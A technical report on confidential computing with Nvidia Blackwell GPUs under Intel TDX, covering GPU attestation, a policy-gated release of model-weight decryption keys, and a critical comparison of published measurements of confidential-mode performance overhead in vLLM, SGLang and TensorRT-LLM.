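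Kostal et al. (2026), at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, propose a common format for attestation results from TDX machines with Nvidia GPUs on Azure in *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*. An optional claim records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", with the possible values true, false and unknown. The format doesn't prescribe how a verifier should establish the answer. They revised the proposal in July, but it remains a draft.

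### Several GPUs, and the switches between them

An eight-GPU VM needs eight GPU reports. According to its *Releases* page, NRAS has offered a stable way to check several devices in one request since October 2024 and added Blackwell support in January 2025. Nvidia added Blackwell's multi-GPU mode to nvtrust, its public collection of attestation tools, in October 2025. The nvtrust *Releases* page shows that this came before the driver that enabled the mode on the B200. Nvidia set 15 September 2026 as the end of support for the older Python tools, so customers now need the C++ toolkit.

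Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request and lists both single- and multi-GPU attestation for the B200. In one of its sample results, one GPU passes, but another has driver and VBIOS versions that don't match their manifests. The overall result is therefore false, but the operator can use each GPU's separate claims to find the faulty one and take it out of service.

On Hopper, attestation also covers the switches. In January 2026, Nvidia released a new Protected PCIe verifier for systems with eight GPUs and four switches.

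The nvtrust release notes up to March 2026 list no equivalent for Blackwell. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch among devices that support SPDM attestation, but not the NVLink 5 switch that Blackwell uses. This omission is weak evidence by itself, since the list also leaves out Hopper's switch, but it fits Yin and Wang's finding that B300 customers can't verify the switches' routes.

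Blackwell customers therefore have no documented way to measure the switches. The switches handle only encrypted data, so measuring them matters less than confirming that the eight GPUs share keys only with one another. Nvidia's list of GPU claims includes an optional entry for a GPU's connections to its switches, but no entry for NVLink keys or the GPUs that hold them. Customers have to trust the measured driver and firmware to restrict the keys to those eight GPUs.

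Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, so the format they propose doesn't cover a model split across several GPUs.

### Releasing a model's decryption key

A developer may want to run its model on eight B200s in another company's data centre without letting that company copy the weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a similar arrangement, in which the developer supplies encrypted weights and a key broker holds the decryption key. The broker is a server that releases secrets only when the attestation evidence satisfies a policy. Nvidia suggests Trustee, an existing broker that sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default in this setup.

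The developer builds a VM image, calculates its expected measurements and gives the broker a policy:

- The TDX module and VM measurements match the approved values.
- The CPU's firmware is current and the VM isn't in debug mode.
- All eight GPUs are B200s with approved driver and VBIOS versions.
- Every GPU passes its measurement check, with secure boot on and debugging off.

The release could then work as follows:

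1. The operator starts the image. Software inside the VM creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. The broker sends a nonce, *N*.
3. The VM passes *N* to the GPUs and collects their reports, *G*₁ to *G*₈.
4. The VM calculates *R* = SHA-512(*N* ‖ *P* ‖ *G*₁ ‖ … ‖ *G*₈), where *P* is its public key. The result is exactly 64 bytes long, and the VM requests a TDX quote that contains it.
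5. The broker has the evidence verified, recalculates *R* and applies the policy.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' decryption key with *P* and sends it.
7. The VM recovers the key, decrypts the weights in private memory and loads them onto the GPUs.

The operator can copy the message in step 6 but can't read it. If *R* didn't include *P*, the operator could substitute its own public key and decrypt the message.

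| What the operator tries | GPU evidence | CPU evidence | Does the broker release the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old GPU firmware that Nvidia has revoked | Fails | Passes | No |
| Old GPU firmware that Nvidia hasn't revoked | Passes | Passes | Only if the policy allows that version |
| A GPU in developer mode | Fails | Passes | No |
| A modified VM image | Passes | Measurements differ | No |
| A report from a GPU elsewhere | Passes | *R* doesn't match | No |

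Old firmware is the easiest case to miss. The verifier fetches the manifest for the firmware version that the GPU reports, so genuine old firmware matches its manifest. Unless Nvidia has revoked that manifest's certificate, the check succeeds even if the firmware has a known flaw. The developer must therefore specify the accepted versions in a policy and update it whenever the operator needs to upgrade.

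The broker needs a separate rule for outdated CPU firmware. In Intel's sample token, both GPUs pass, but the processor's status is "OutOfDate" and the token lists six security advisories. Intel still issues the token, so a broker that checks only for a valid signature would miss the warning. NRAS rejects pre-release GPU drivers unless the client opts in, so the broker shouldn't let the operator choose that setting.

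Attestation fails when a GPU is in developer mode. The VM has a separate debug setting, which is more dangerous because, according to Kostal and colleagues, it gives the host access to the VM's private memory, where the decrypted weights would be. GPU attestation doesn't cover this setting, so the broker has to check it in the TDX quote.

A modified image can contain a driver that copies the weights out of the VM. The GPU reports would still pass, as the forum developer discovered, but the VM's TDX measurements would differ from the approved ones. A broker that checked only the GPU reports would release the key.

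Software that starts after the VM boots creates another security gap. In C8s, the CPU measures a whole Kubernetes node, a machine that can run several customers' programs. Confidential AI, which runs C8s, points out that two programs on the same node have the same launch measurements, so either could request the other's secrets. Its system therefore also checks the identity of the program requesting a key. A different program, or the approved program with different settings, can obtain the encrypted weights but not the key.

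### What a valid report does not show

Matching measurements identify the approved software but don't show that it is free of bugs. An attacker can take over the model server with a malicious request without changing the files on disk or their measurements. The developer has to test the VM's software and rely on Nvidia for the GPU's closed firmware.

A report also doesn't show what the software did after launch. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup. Kostal and colleagues say their result applies only to the moment when the VM collected the evidence, and they require a new attestation if the hardware changes. Their sample token is valid for eight hours, while Intel's expires after five minutes. The developer can't take back a key that the VM has already received, even if the token is short-lived.

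Repeated attestation narrows this gap. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a network of validators that repeatedly checks whether each machine is in a valid confidential state. These checks could detect a GPU that restarted in another mode, but probably not an attacker who took over a running program without changing anything the hardware measures.

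Standard attestation also doesn't prove where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the VM's evidence with evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how the machine started. The infrastructure provider vouches for the TPM, and cross-checks between the two sets of measurements show that they come from the same physical server. The paper proves in a formal model that the design works even if the host's software is malicious. But the customer has to trust the infrastructure provider, so the design suits someone who trusts a cloud company and wants to confirm that a VM is in that company's data centre. It would be much less useful against a provider that lies about its own machines.

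The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* takes a simpler approach and requires later attestation requests to come from the same IP address. This makes it harder to move a VM unnoticed, but an operator could still route traffic from another site through the approved address.

A GPU report doesn't show how much computing the GPU has performed. Nvidia's claims don't include a count of operations, running time or energy use, so a GPU that has trained a model for a month can produce the same claims, apart from the nonce, as one that has been idle. The VM's software could record the work and put a hash of the record in the CPU evidence, but the record would be only as reliable as that software and would cover only the work done in that VM.

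## Why confidential mode slows a workload, and which fixes help

Confidential mode slows a running workload when the CPU and GPU exchange commands or data, because every exchange crosses a protected boundary. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost its normal speed, so the slowdown depends on how often the serving software crosses the boundary and whether it has to wait each time. Attestation usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow individual requests.

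### Arithmetic runs at normal speed

Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 and measured 1,574 trillion operations per second with confidential mode off and 1,570 trillion with it on. They then recorded 96,000 multiplications in one CUDA graph, so the CPU was not involved between the first and the last. The sequence took 7.03 seconds with the mode off and 7.04 seconds with it on. In a separate test, GPU memory lost 9% of its speed with the mode on, which they don't explain. The 96,000 multiplications also read their weights from GPU memory but showed no comparable loss.

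Researchers had found the same pattern on Hopper. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, broke a program's running time on an H100 into parts. In simplified form, their model is

total time = (1 − α)*C* + *L* + (1 − β)*K* + *O*

*C* is the time spent copying data, *L* the time spent launching kernels, *K* the time the kernels run, and *O* everything else, such as allocating memory. α is the share of copying that overlaps with other work, and β is the share of kernel time that overlaps with launches. Confidential mode raised *C* and *L* but left *K* almost unchanged, except in programs that use unified memory, where kernels have to wait for encrypted pages to arrive. The later work on Blackwell shows that confidential mode also reduces α, and for language models the lost overlap can matter more than the longer copies.

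### The cost of a launch

Asad and Grunseid measured *L* on its own with a small CUDA program that used no serving software. On a single B200, a kernel launch took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12 microseconds. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about 1.6 microseconds either way.

Verma and Drean found a similar ratio on the B300, where launch time rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. On Hopper, confidential mode only about doubled launch time. Both teams also found that launches on Blackwell take roughly twice as long when the confidential VM has several GPUs instead of one. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds in an eight-GPU VM. Hopper doesn't have this additional slowdown, and nobody outside Nvidia has explained why Blackwell does.

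Asad and Grunseid attribute the extra time to the encrypted command channel between the driver and the GPU's system processor. Encryption itself probably accounts for little of that time, since Verma and Drean found that most of the delay came from the setup before it.

A dozen microseconds matters because a model makes so many launches. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that imitates one decode step of a 36-layer model, with 181 launches. They ran it in eager mode, where the CPU launches every kernel separately, and in graph mode, where the CPU replays the whole step with one command.

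| | Mode off | Mode on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

The GPU did the same arithmetic in both cases, so nearly all the slowdown came from submitting the work. At 12.25 microseconds each, the 181 launches account for only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added to the eager step. Either each launch added closer to 20 microseconds in this program, or something else slowed down too.

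### Working through a vLLM example

Real serving software falls between these two extremes. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, uses CUDA graphs by default but splits each step at every attention layer, so the CPU still has to submit each step in many pieces.

Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, in vLLM on one B200, with eight requests at a time. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, one per request, so the time per step is

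- 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 ms with confidential mode off
- 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 ms with it on.

Confidential mode adds 2.28 milliseconds to each step, equal to about 185 launches at 12.3 microseconds each. The share of throughput lost is the added time divided by the total step time, here 2.28/6.79, or 34%. Larger batches take longer per step, so the same 2.28 milliseconds is a smaller share of the total. Asad and Grunseid expect the increase in step time to fall from 50% towards 15% at the batch sizes that production services use.

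Asad and Grunseid present this run as confirmation of the launch-cost model, but they got the count of 185 launches by dividing the slowdown by the launch cost. Counting the launches separately would have been a stronger test. Launches also may not explain the whole 2.28-millisecond slowdown, because the CPU can normally submit kernels while the GPU works on earlier ones. Even at 15.7 microseconds each, 185 launches take 2.9 milliseconds, which would fit inside a 4.51-millisecond step. Something must have prevented the CPU from working ahead. Later in the paper, they use vLLM's 50% slowdown as an example of a different problem, the way the CPU reads back each token.

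### How reading back a token stalls the GPU

At the end of each decode step, the GPU outputs the next token for each request, and that token, only a few bytes, must be copied to the CPU. Without confidential mode, the scheduler, the part of the serving software that assigns work to the GPU, queues an asynchronous copy. It then prepares and launches the next step while the copy runs in the background, so the GPU has new work as soon as it finishes.

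In confidential mode, the token has to pass through a bounce buffer, and the CPU has to decrypt it. Verma and Drean explain that the copy, though meant to be asynchronous, can then block the scheduler until the copy finishes. The GPU completes step *N* while the scheduler is still inside the copy call and hasn't prepared step *N* + 1.

Asad and Grunseid tested three models on a single B200 using SGLang:

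| Model | Overlap in normal use | SGLang version | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Unpatched | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | No | Unpatched | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | Patched | Between −0.2% and 0.6% |

With 64 simultaneous requests, Qwen3-8B took 8.28 milliseconds per token in confidential mode, up from 5.48 with the mode off. The GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts. If encryption had slowed the GPU, it would have stayed busy, so these figures suggest it was waiting for instructions.

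Confidential mode slowed Nemotron only a little because SGLang runs the model without overlapping in either mode. SGLang turns overlapping off because part of the model updates an internal state that depends on the previous step.

The patched result is the most encouraging, but it comes from a much larger model than the unpatched result, and a fixed delay matters less when each step takes longer. This also applies to Nemotron, whose steps took about 22 milliseconds at 64 requests. Adding Qwen3-8B's 2.8 milliseconds to such a step would have reduced throughput by 11%, so the longer step explains some of the contrast between the two models, and the absence of overlap explains the rest. Asad and Grunseid report better evidence for the patch elsewhere in the paper, where it cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. They don't name the model, but both times are close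 to those of Qwen3-8B.

The patch also doesn't eliminate the slowdown for every workload. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median remaining slowdown was 1.2%, and the largest was 6.5%, with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers.

### "The Serialized Bridge"

Yin and Wang made the most detailed study of what happens at the boundary. They used a server with two RTX PRO 6000 cards and another with eight B300s, both under Intel TDX, and repeated some tests on a Hopper H200 to see whether the effects were unique to Blackwell. They first measured individual copies, then profiled vLLM and changed it one piece at a time.

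They concluded that the connection between the VM and the GPU behaves as if it can handle only one transfer at a time. A program opens a CUDA context, its session with the GPU, and can create several streams, or queues of work, within it. Streams normally run copies in parallel, but they didn't in confidential mode, where small copies took 40 microseconds each with one stream and 39 with sixteen. Asynchronous copies blocked the CPU, as Verma and Drean also found. Extra contexts did help, and several processes together could send 34 GB/s to a B300, three times the rate of a single context.

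Yin and Wang also estimate that each crossing adds a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds. This can't apply to every copy, since their own small copies took about 40 microseconds. They inferred the estimate from timing inside the VM and did not trace the driver, so the lower measured times are a safer guide for simple copies.

#### How much serving slowed down

The loss on a B300 depended on the workload:

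| Workload | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B at a low, fixed request rate | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2,357 tokens/s | 2,022 tokens/s | −14% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | −25% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −28% |
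| Restoring a KV cache, time to first token | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |

Yin and Wang summarise the serving loss as 13–27%, but some of their other tests showed larger losses. One small model with speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, ran up to 2.4 times slower. The first row looks good mainly because the server was idle much of the time, so a service running near capacity would probably do worse.

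Faster GPUs lose a larger share of their performance in confidential mode. In one comparison, vLLM lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on a B300, because the B300 finished its arithmetic sooner while the delay at the boundary stayed about the same.

#### Finding the cause

Yin and Wang profiled Qwen3.6-27B with 128 simultaneous requests to find the cause of the slowdown. One kind of call, which allocates new pinned memory and copies a small list of numbers to the GPU, took 1,389 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 32. The profile contained 1,138 of these calls, which accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost.

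Avoiding new memory allocations didn't help, and neither did combining small copies or removing extra streams. None of these patches changed the time per token by more than about a millisecond, out of roughly 30. The profile had probably shown where the CPU was waiting, but not what it was waiting for.

The change that worked was to turn off overlapping altogether, which takes a single vLLM setting:

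| Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping on (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Overlapping off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Overlapping normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step. In confidential mode it added about 4 milliseconds, because the copies still ran one after another and the software spent time coordinating them. On the H200 it made no difference.

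Turning off overlapping recovered 554 of the 972 tokens per second lost to confidential mode, or 57%. With overlapping off in both cases, confidential mode reduced throughput by only about 1%. But a customer would compare the result with an ordinary server at its default settings, and that loss was still 9%. For the larger Qwen mixture-of-experts model, Yin and Wang report that the setting removed about 80% of the penalty, but throughput rose from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second, still 19% below the normal 5,282.

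Their second remedy keeps the overlap but moves the blocking copy to a separate worker thread, using about 30 lines of new code. With 512 simultaneous requests, throughput rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on an ordinary server. The patch therefore closed about half the gap. Yin and Wang describe it as closing up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the share of normal throughput that the patched server reached. They lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test. On the H200, the same idea improved throughput by 6–7%.

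#### Restoring a KV cache and loading a model

The KV-cache test restored 1.1 GiB from the CPU's memory for each request. At the measured copying speeds, lower bandwidth explains less than 0.1 seconds of the 0.53 seconds that confidential mode added. The rest came from the large copies competing with the scheduler's small ones for a single channel. Turning off overlapping cut the wait from 935 to 413 milliseconds, close to the 405 milliseconds measured without confidential mode.

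A second fix was to move less data. By default, vLLM copied large parts of the cache to the CPU and seldom reused them. When Yin and Wang configured it to copy only blocks that had appeared at least twice, the amount copied fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB on the RTX PRO 6000, and the time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

Loading GPT-OSS-120B onto a B300 took 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader and 8.4 seconds with a loader that spreads the work over eight contexts opened in advance. Yin and Wang call this a 34-fold slowdown in their abstract, but both loaders ran in confidential mode, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the mode slows loading. The model's files total 59 GiB, which a single context could copy in about 6 seconds at the measured 11 GB/s. Most of the 287 seconds must therefore come from the loader. The 8.4 seconds exclude about 9 seconds that the improved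 loader spends opening contexts before the load and closing them afterward.

Most of the B300 results come from single runs, so they are reliable for large effects, such as a doubled waiting time, but not for differences of a few per cent.

#### Launches or copies?

Yin and Wang reject launch overhead as an explanation for their results, which seems to contradict Asad and Grunseid. They report that eager mode slowed vLLM equally with confidential mode on and off, but Verma and Drean found that it added 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's overhead.

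The two explanations probably apply to different loads. With 128 requests, each step takes more than 20 milliseconds, which gives the CPU plenty of time to submit launches in advance. With overlapping off, Yin and Wang found only 0.36 milliseconds of extra time per step, far less than 185 launches would add if the GPU had to wait for each one. Asad and Grunseid's Nemotron runs show nearly the same extra time, 0.33 to 0.36 milliseconds. At small batch sizes, or in eager mode, the GPU finishes sooner and is more likely to have to wait for launches.

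### What each fix does

Software can reduce the number of crossings, as CUDA graphs do, or stop the scheduler from waiting for them. Nvidia helped extend CUDA graphs in SGLang from decode to prefill and to batches that mix the two. The graphs are worth using in either mode. Asad and Grunseid found that, with 16 requests to Nemotron, adding prefill graphs cut the time to first token from 1,058 to 355 milliseconds with confidential mode off, and from 1,114 to 380 with it on. Recording more of the step isn't always better, though. Yin and Wang found that full graphs in vLLM ran slightly slower than the default split ones.

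The copy still blocks the thread that runs it, but that is now the worker thread, which has no other work, so the scheduler can prepare the next step in the meantime. SGLang's patched version and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM both work this way.

A third fix changes how FlashInfer, a library of GPU functions for language models, chooses its kernels. Its autotuner times several versions of the same operation and keeps the fastest. With CUDA's faulty timer, it might choose a slow version in confidential mode, so the patched autotuner reads a clock register on the GPU instead. Nobody has published the patch's separate effect on speed, and the patch probably matters less now that Nvidia has repaired the timer.

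Fused operations combine several kernels into one, which reduces kernel launches and memory accesses. Nvidia's multicast-free version of SGLang's fused all-reduce keeps this benefit on Blackwell, but it helps only models that span several GPUs.

Avoiding pinned memory may help, and TensorRT-LLM now does this for some transfers. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, which concerns the H100, the unified-memory driver encrypts and moves memory that a program allocates as pinned, while CUDA's user-level driver handles ordinary copies. This could explain why pinned copies are slower, which puzzled Verma and Drean, but the reply includes no timings.

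An earlier approach, *PipeLLM* (2024), designed for the H100, hides the encryption delay by predicting which data the model will need next and encrypting it in advance. It must also predict the order, because each message uses the next value of a counter. One wrong guess can force the CPU to re-encrypt everything after it. Yin and Wang's results suggest that this would help less with the small copies in decode, where queuing for the channel adds more delay than the encryption.

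Some common optimisations become counterproductive in confidential mode. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%, because it adds exchanges between CPU and GPU. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, Park, Thans and colleagues (2026) found that moving the KV cache to the CPU and back could make requests take up to 50% longer than recomputing it. Splitting a long prompt into chunks also raised the overhead, since each chunk needs another round of encrypted messages.

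### Does existing code run unchanged?

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia wants existing code to work in confidential mode without changes, "as far as possible". Existing code mostly does run correctly. The researchers ran standard versions of vLLM and SGLang, and the models worked. The exceptions mainly involve memory and measurement tools. In another forum thread, *UVM in confidential computing mode*, a respondent acknowledges problems with some uses of pinned memory.

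The promise that a workload can move to confidential mode unchanged doesn't hold for speed. Unmodified SGLang lost more than a third of its throughput on Qwen3-8B, and unmodified vLLM lost a similar share on Qwen3.5-9B. Nvidia's headline figure of up to 98% of normal performance comes from SGLang with additional changes to both SGLang and FlashInfer. Verma and Drean acknowledge that such tuning departs from the promise, and they expect later drivers to handle some of it.

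The version of the serving software can matter more than the choice of program. Park and colleagues found that in confidential mode vLLM lost 1–13% of its throughput and SGLang 3–66%, while Verma and Drean found that patched SGLang performed much better than unmodified vLLM. Published overheads for either program are therefore of little use unless they state the version and patches. Before renting confidential GPUs, a customer should check that the software includes the worker thread for readback, then time their own model with confidential mode on and off.

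## Measured overhead on Blackwell compared with Hopper

In tests of complete workloads, confidential mode on Blackwell reduced server throughput by anywhere from nothing to more than half. Differences in serving software explain much of that range. Large models on patched software mostly lose 1–8%, while unmodified vLLM on a busy Blackwell GPU loses about 13–30%. In the two studies that ran vLLM on both generations, Hopper lost about half as much as Blackwell. Confidential mode reduces training throughput on a single eight-GPU server by 10–32%, with no clear difference between the generations.

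### The tests and who ran them

Four groups have published results for whole workloads on Blackwell. All four used Intel TDX and an Nvidia 595-series driver, and all four benefit if customers believe the overhead is low.

| Group | GPUs | Software | What changed between runs | Runs per setting | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300s, number not given | Patched SGLang | Confidential mode; unclear whether the baseline VM used TDX | Not given | Makes the GPUs |
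| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Mostly patched SGLang for the largest models; Megatron for training | GPU mode and TDX together | One, but five at the main test point | Work for Confidential.ai |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s and eight H200s | vLLM, patched SGLang and TensorRT-LLM; NeMo AutoModel for training | GPU mode and TDX together | Mostly one | Tinfoil sells confidential inference |
| Yin and Wang | B300, RTX PRO 6000 and H200 | vLLM | Confidential mode; on the H200, TDX as well | Mostly one on the B300 | Phala runs a confidential AI platform |

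Companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing have published unfavorable results. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) lists losses of up to 27.6%, and Tinfoil published cases in which the technology underlying its product more than doubles latency. A company can still influence the result through its choice of model, load and baseline, so these choices matter as much as the percentage.

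Relying on single runs is another weakness. Asad and Grunseid estimate that results normally vary by about two percentage points between runs. They also found that earlier programs can leave a confidential GPU in a faulty state where it appears fully busy but works more slowly. One early test showed a 16% loss on a workload that actually lost 2%, so they restarted the system before each run they reported.

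The studies also differ in whether they report the loss of throughput or the rise in time per token. If each token takes a fraction *r* longer and the number of requests stays the same, throughput falls by *r*/(1 + *r*). A 30% rise in time per token therefore reduces throughput by 23%, and a 118% rise reduces it by 54%.

### Nvidia's 98% figure

On its product page, Nvidia calls Blackwell the "most performant" confidential computing solution when the host supports TEE-I/O. Le Monde Informatique headlined its interview with an Nvidia director, *Entretien Dion Harris, directeur HPC et IA pour l'industrie chez Nvidia*, with a promise that confidential computing would not affect performance.

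The company's own test, published in 2026, gives a less tidy picture. Nvidia ran Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, on B300s and asked for answers of 1,024 tokens. It varied the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompt:

| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
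| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Nvidia claims 98% of normal performance in its subtitle, but only two of the 14 settings reached it. The median loss was 3.5%, so 96–97% would describe the results better. The average loss was 2.8% for longer prompts and 4.9% for short ones. The time per output token rose by 0.9–8.1%.

Nvidia lists time to first token among the metrics it collected but does not report the results, which matter for chat services because users notice the wait before an answer begins. Nvidia also does not give the number of GPUs. The test must have used at least two, because the model's weights need about 397 GB at one byte per parameter and a B300 has 288 GB of memory.

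The table may also understate the overhead of confidential mode, because Nvidia ran the baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which is meant to speed up exchanges between GPUs. Customers who normally benefit from that option lose more performance by turning on confidential mode than the table shows.

A loss of a few per cent is still believable for this kind of model on patched software, because Asad and Grunseid measured a similar loss on B200s. Nvidia's data don't support a claim of "no effect", and they don't cover unpatched software.

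### Confidential.ai's tests on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid did most of their multi-GPU work with MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, about 6 billion of which are active for each token. In their main test configuration, the server handled 32 requests at once, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer, and tensor parallelism split the model across all eight GPUs.

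The test was run five times in each mode in each of two sessions. The median loss was 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in the other. On four GPUs it was 1.5%. These are the best-supported numbers for multi-GPU inference on Blackwell because no other group has repeated its measurements this way.

#### Short answers cost more

With the same prompts and number of requests, the loss depended heavily on the length of the answer. The last column converts each result into the extra time that the server needed to finish 32 requests:

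| Answer length | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Loss | Extra time per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 2,048 tokens, one run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.28 s |
| 2,048 tokens, repeated (session 1) | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.95 s |
| 2,048 tokens, repeated (session 2) | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% | 0.73 s |

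Asad and Grunseid describe the loss as falling from 14% to about 1%. The 1% comes from a single run, and another run at the same settings gave 4.8%. For long answers, 3% is the better figure, based on their repeated tests.

Apart from that one run, confidential mode added 0.7 to 1 second per 32 requests, regardless of answer length. The delay therefore seems to occur once per request, so it makes up a smaller share of the total time when answers are longer. For a service that classifies documents or returns one-line answers, losses should be closer to 14% than 3%.

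Asad and Grunseid attribute this overhead to prefill, when the GPUs exchange encrypted partial results for the whole prompt. But the server lost no throughput with 16 requests and prompts of 32,768 tokens, which fits that explanation badly. Those 16 prompts contain 16 times as many tokens as the 32 short ones, so overhead proportional to prompt length would have added about 13 seconds to a batch that took 28 seconds. A fixed delay of roughly 25 milliseconds per request fits both results, though the tests don't show what causes it. If the cause is in the software, Nvidia or the makers of serving software could remove it.

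#### Longer prompts under two kinds of parallelism

Prompt length had opposite effects in two further tests. In one, tensor parallelism split MiniMax's attention layers across pairs of GPUs. In the other, each GPU handled the attention layers for its own requests while the experts of Qwen3.5-397B were spread over eight GPUs:

| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, with tensor parallelism, four GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, without tensor parallelism, eight GPUs |
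|---|---|---|
| 4k tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8k tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16k tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32k tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

For every 32 requests, confidential mode added 0.7 seconds to the MiniMax run at 4k tokens and 3.1 seconds at 32k. For Qwen, it added between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds at every length, even though the total run time more than quadrupled.

The mechanism is plausible, because tensor parallelism requires the GPUs to exchange data for every token of the prompt. However, the two tests differed in model, number of GPUs and number format as well as parallelism, although Asad and Grunseid say that only the parallelism differed. Both tests also ran without overlapped scheduling, with CUDA graphs only partly enabled, and with answers of only 256 tokens. With SGLang's normal settings and 2,048-token answers, MiniMax lost no performance at 32k tokens, even with eight-way tensor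 parallelism. Customers with long prompts have good reason to try expert parallelism and compare it with tensor parallelism on their own model.

#### Using fewer GPUs

Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced encrypted traffic and lowered the overhead from 3% to 1.5%, but the gain from not splitting the model more than necessary is much larger. In confidential mode, four GPUs produced 2,420 tokens per second at the main test point, about 97% of what eight produced. Two four-GPU copies of the model, each with 32 requests, would therefore produce about 4,840 tokens per second if they didn't slow each other down, compared with the 3,943 that one eight-GPU copy produced with 64 requests.

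#### Memory and electricity

Confidential mode reserves about 700 MB of a B200's memory, out of 183 GB. Even a large KV cache would barely notice the difference.

With unpatched SGLang and 64 requests to Qwen3-8B, turning on confidential computing mode raised energy per token by 29%, from 0.062 to 0.080 joules, calculated from Asad and Grunseid's figures. The GPU drew less power because it was often idle, but it also produced far fewer tokens. For Nemotron, whose throughput hardly changed, energy per token stayed the same. Asad and Grunseid conclude that the mode doesn't affect energy use, but their evidence concerns power, which is energy per second.

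### Tinfoil's tests of tuned and untuned software

Asad and Grunseid ran their eight-GPU inference tests only on patched software. Verma and Drean compared patched and unpatched programs on the same B300 server. Confidential mode increased the time between tokens by as little as 1% with TensorRT-LLM, which Nvidia has adapted to that mode. With unmodified vLLM, the increase was about 30% when the GPUs were busy and more than 100% when they were lightly loaded.

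The worst results came from Kimi K2.6, a large model that they split across all eight GPUs:

| Load on unmodified vLLM | Rise in time between tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 request, short prompts | 118% |
| 4 requests, short prompts | 99% |
| 16 requests, long prompts | 69% |
| 32 requests, long prompts | 49% |

This table doesn't separate the effects of request count and prompt length, because the two change together. Verma and Drean isolated length better in a test on a single B300. With eight requests to Gemma 4 31B, the throughput loss fell from 22% to 11% when they raised the prompt from 128 to 8,192 tokens and the answer from 128 to 512.

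With one request at a time, Tinfoil's latency more than doubled, while Confidential.ai measured no loss. Both companies used eight Blackwell GPUs with eight-way tensor parallelism. Their models and GPU versions differed, but the most likely explanation for the large gap is that Confidential.ai used a patched version of SGLang with extensive CUDA graphs.

Splitting Kimi across four GPUs instead of eight also helped. With one request, the server kept 59% of its normal throughput on four GPUs and 46% on eight. With 128 requests, it kept 73% on four and 68% on eight. Confidential.ai found the same pattern with much smaller losses, so avoiding unnecessary splits seems to help with both kinds of software.

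#### Speculative decoding

Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raises the overhead on one B300 from 21–26% to about 70%, but the feature can still be worth using. If those percentages measure latency, as most of Tinfoil's inference figures do, speculative decoding speeds up confidential inference when it makes the model more than about 1.4 times as fast (1.7 ÷ 1.235) on an ordinary server. A model that becomes twice as fast there would still run faster with it in confidential mode, but one that gains only 20% would run more slowly.

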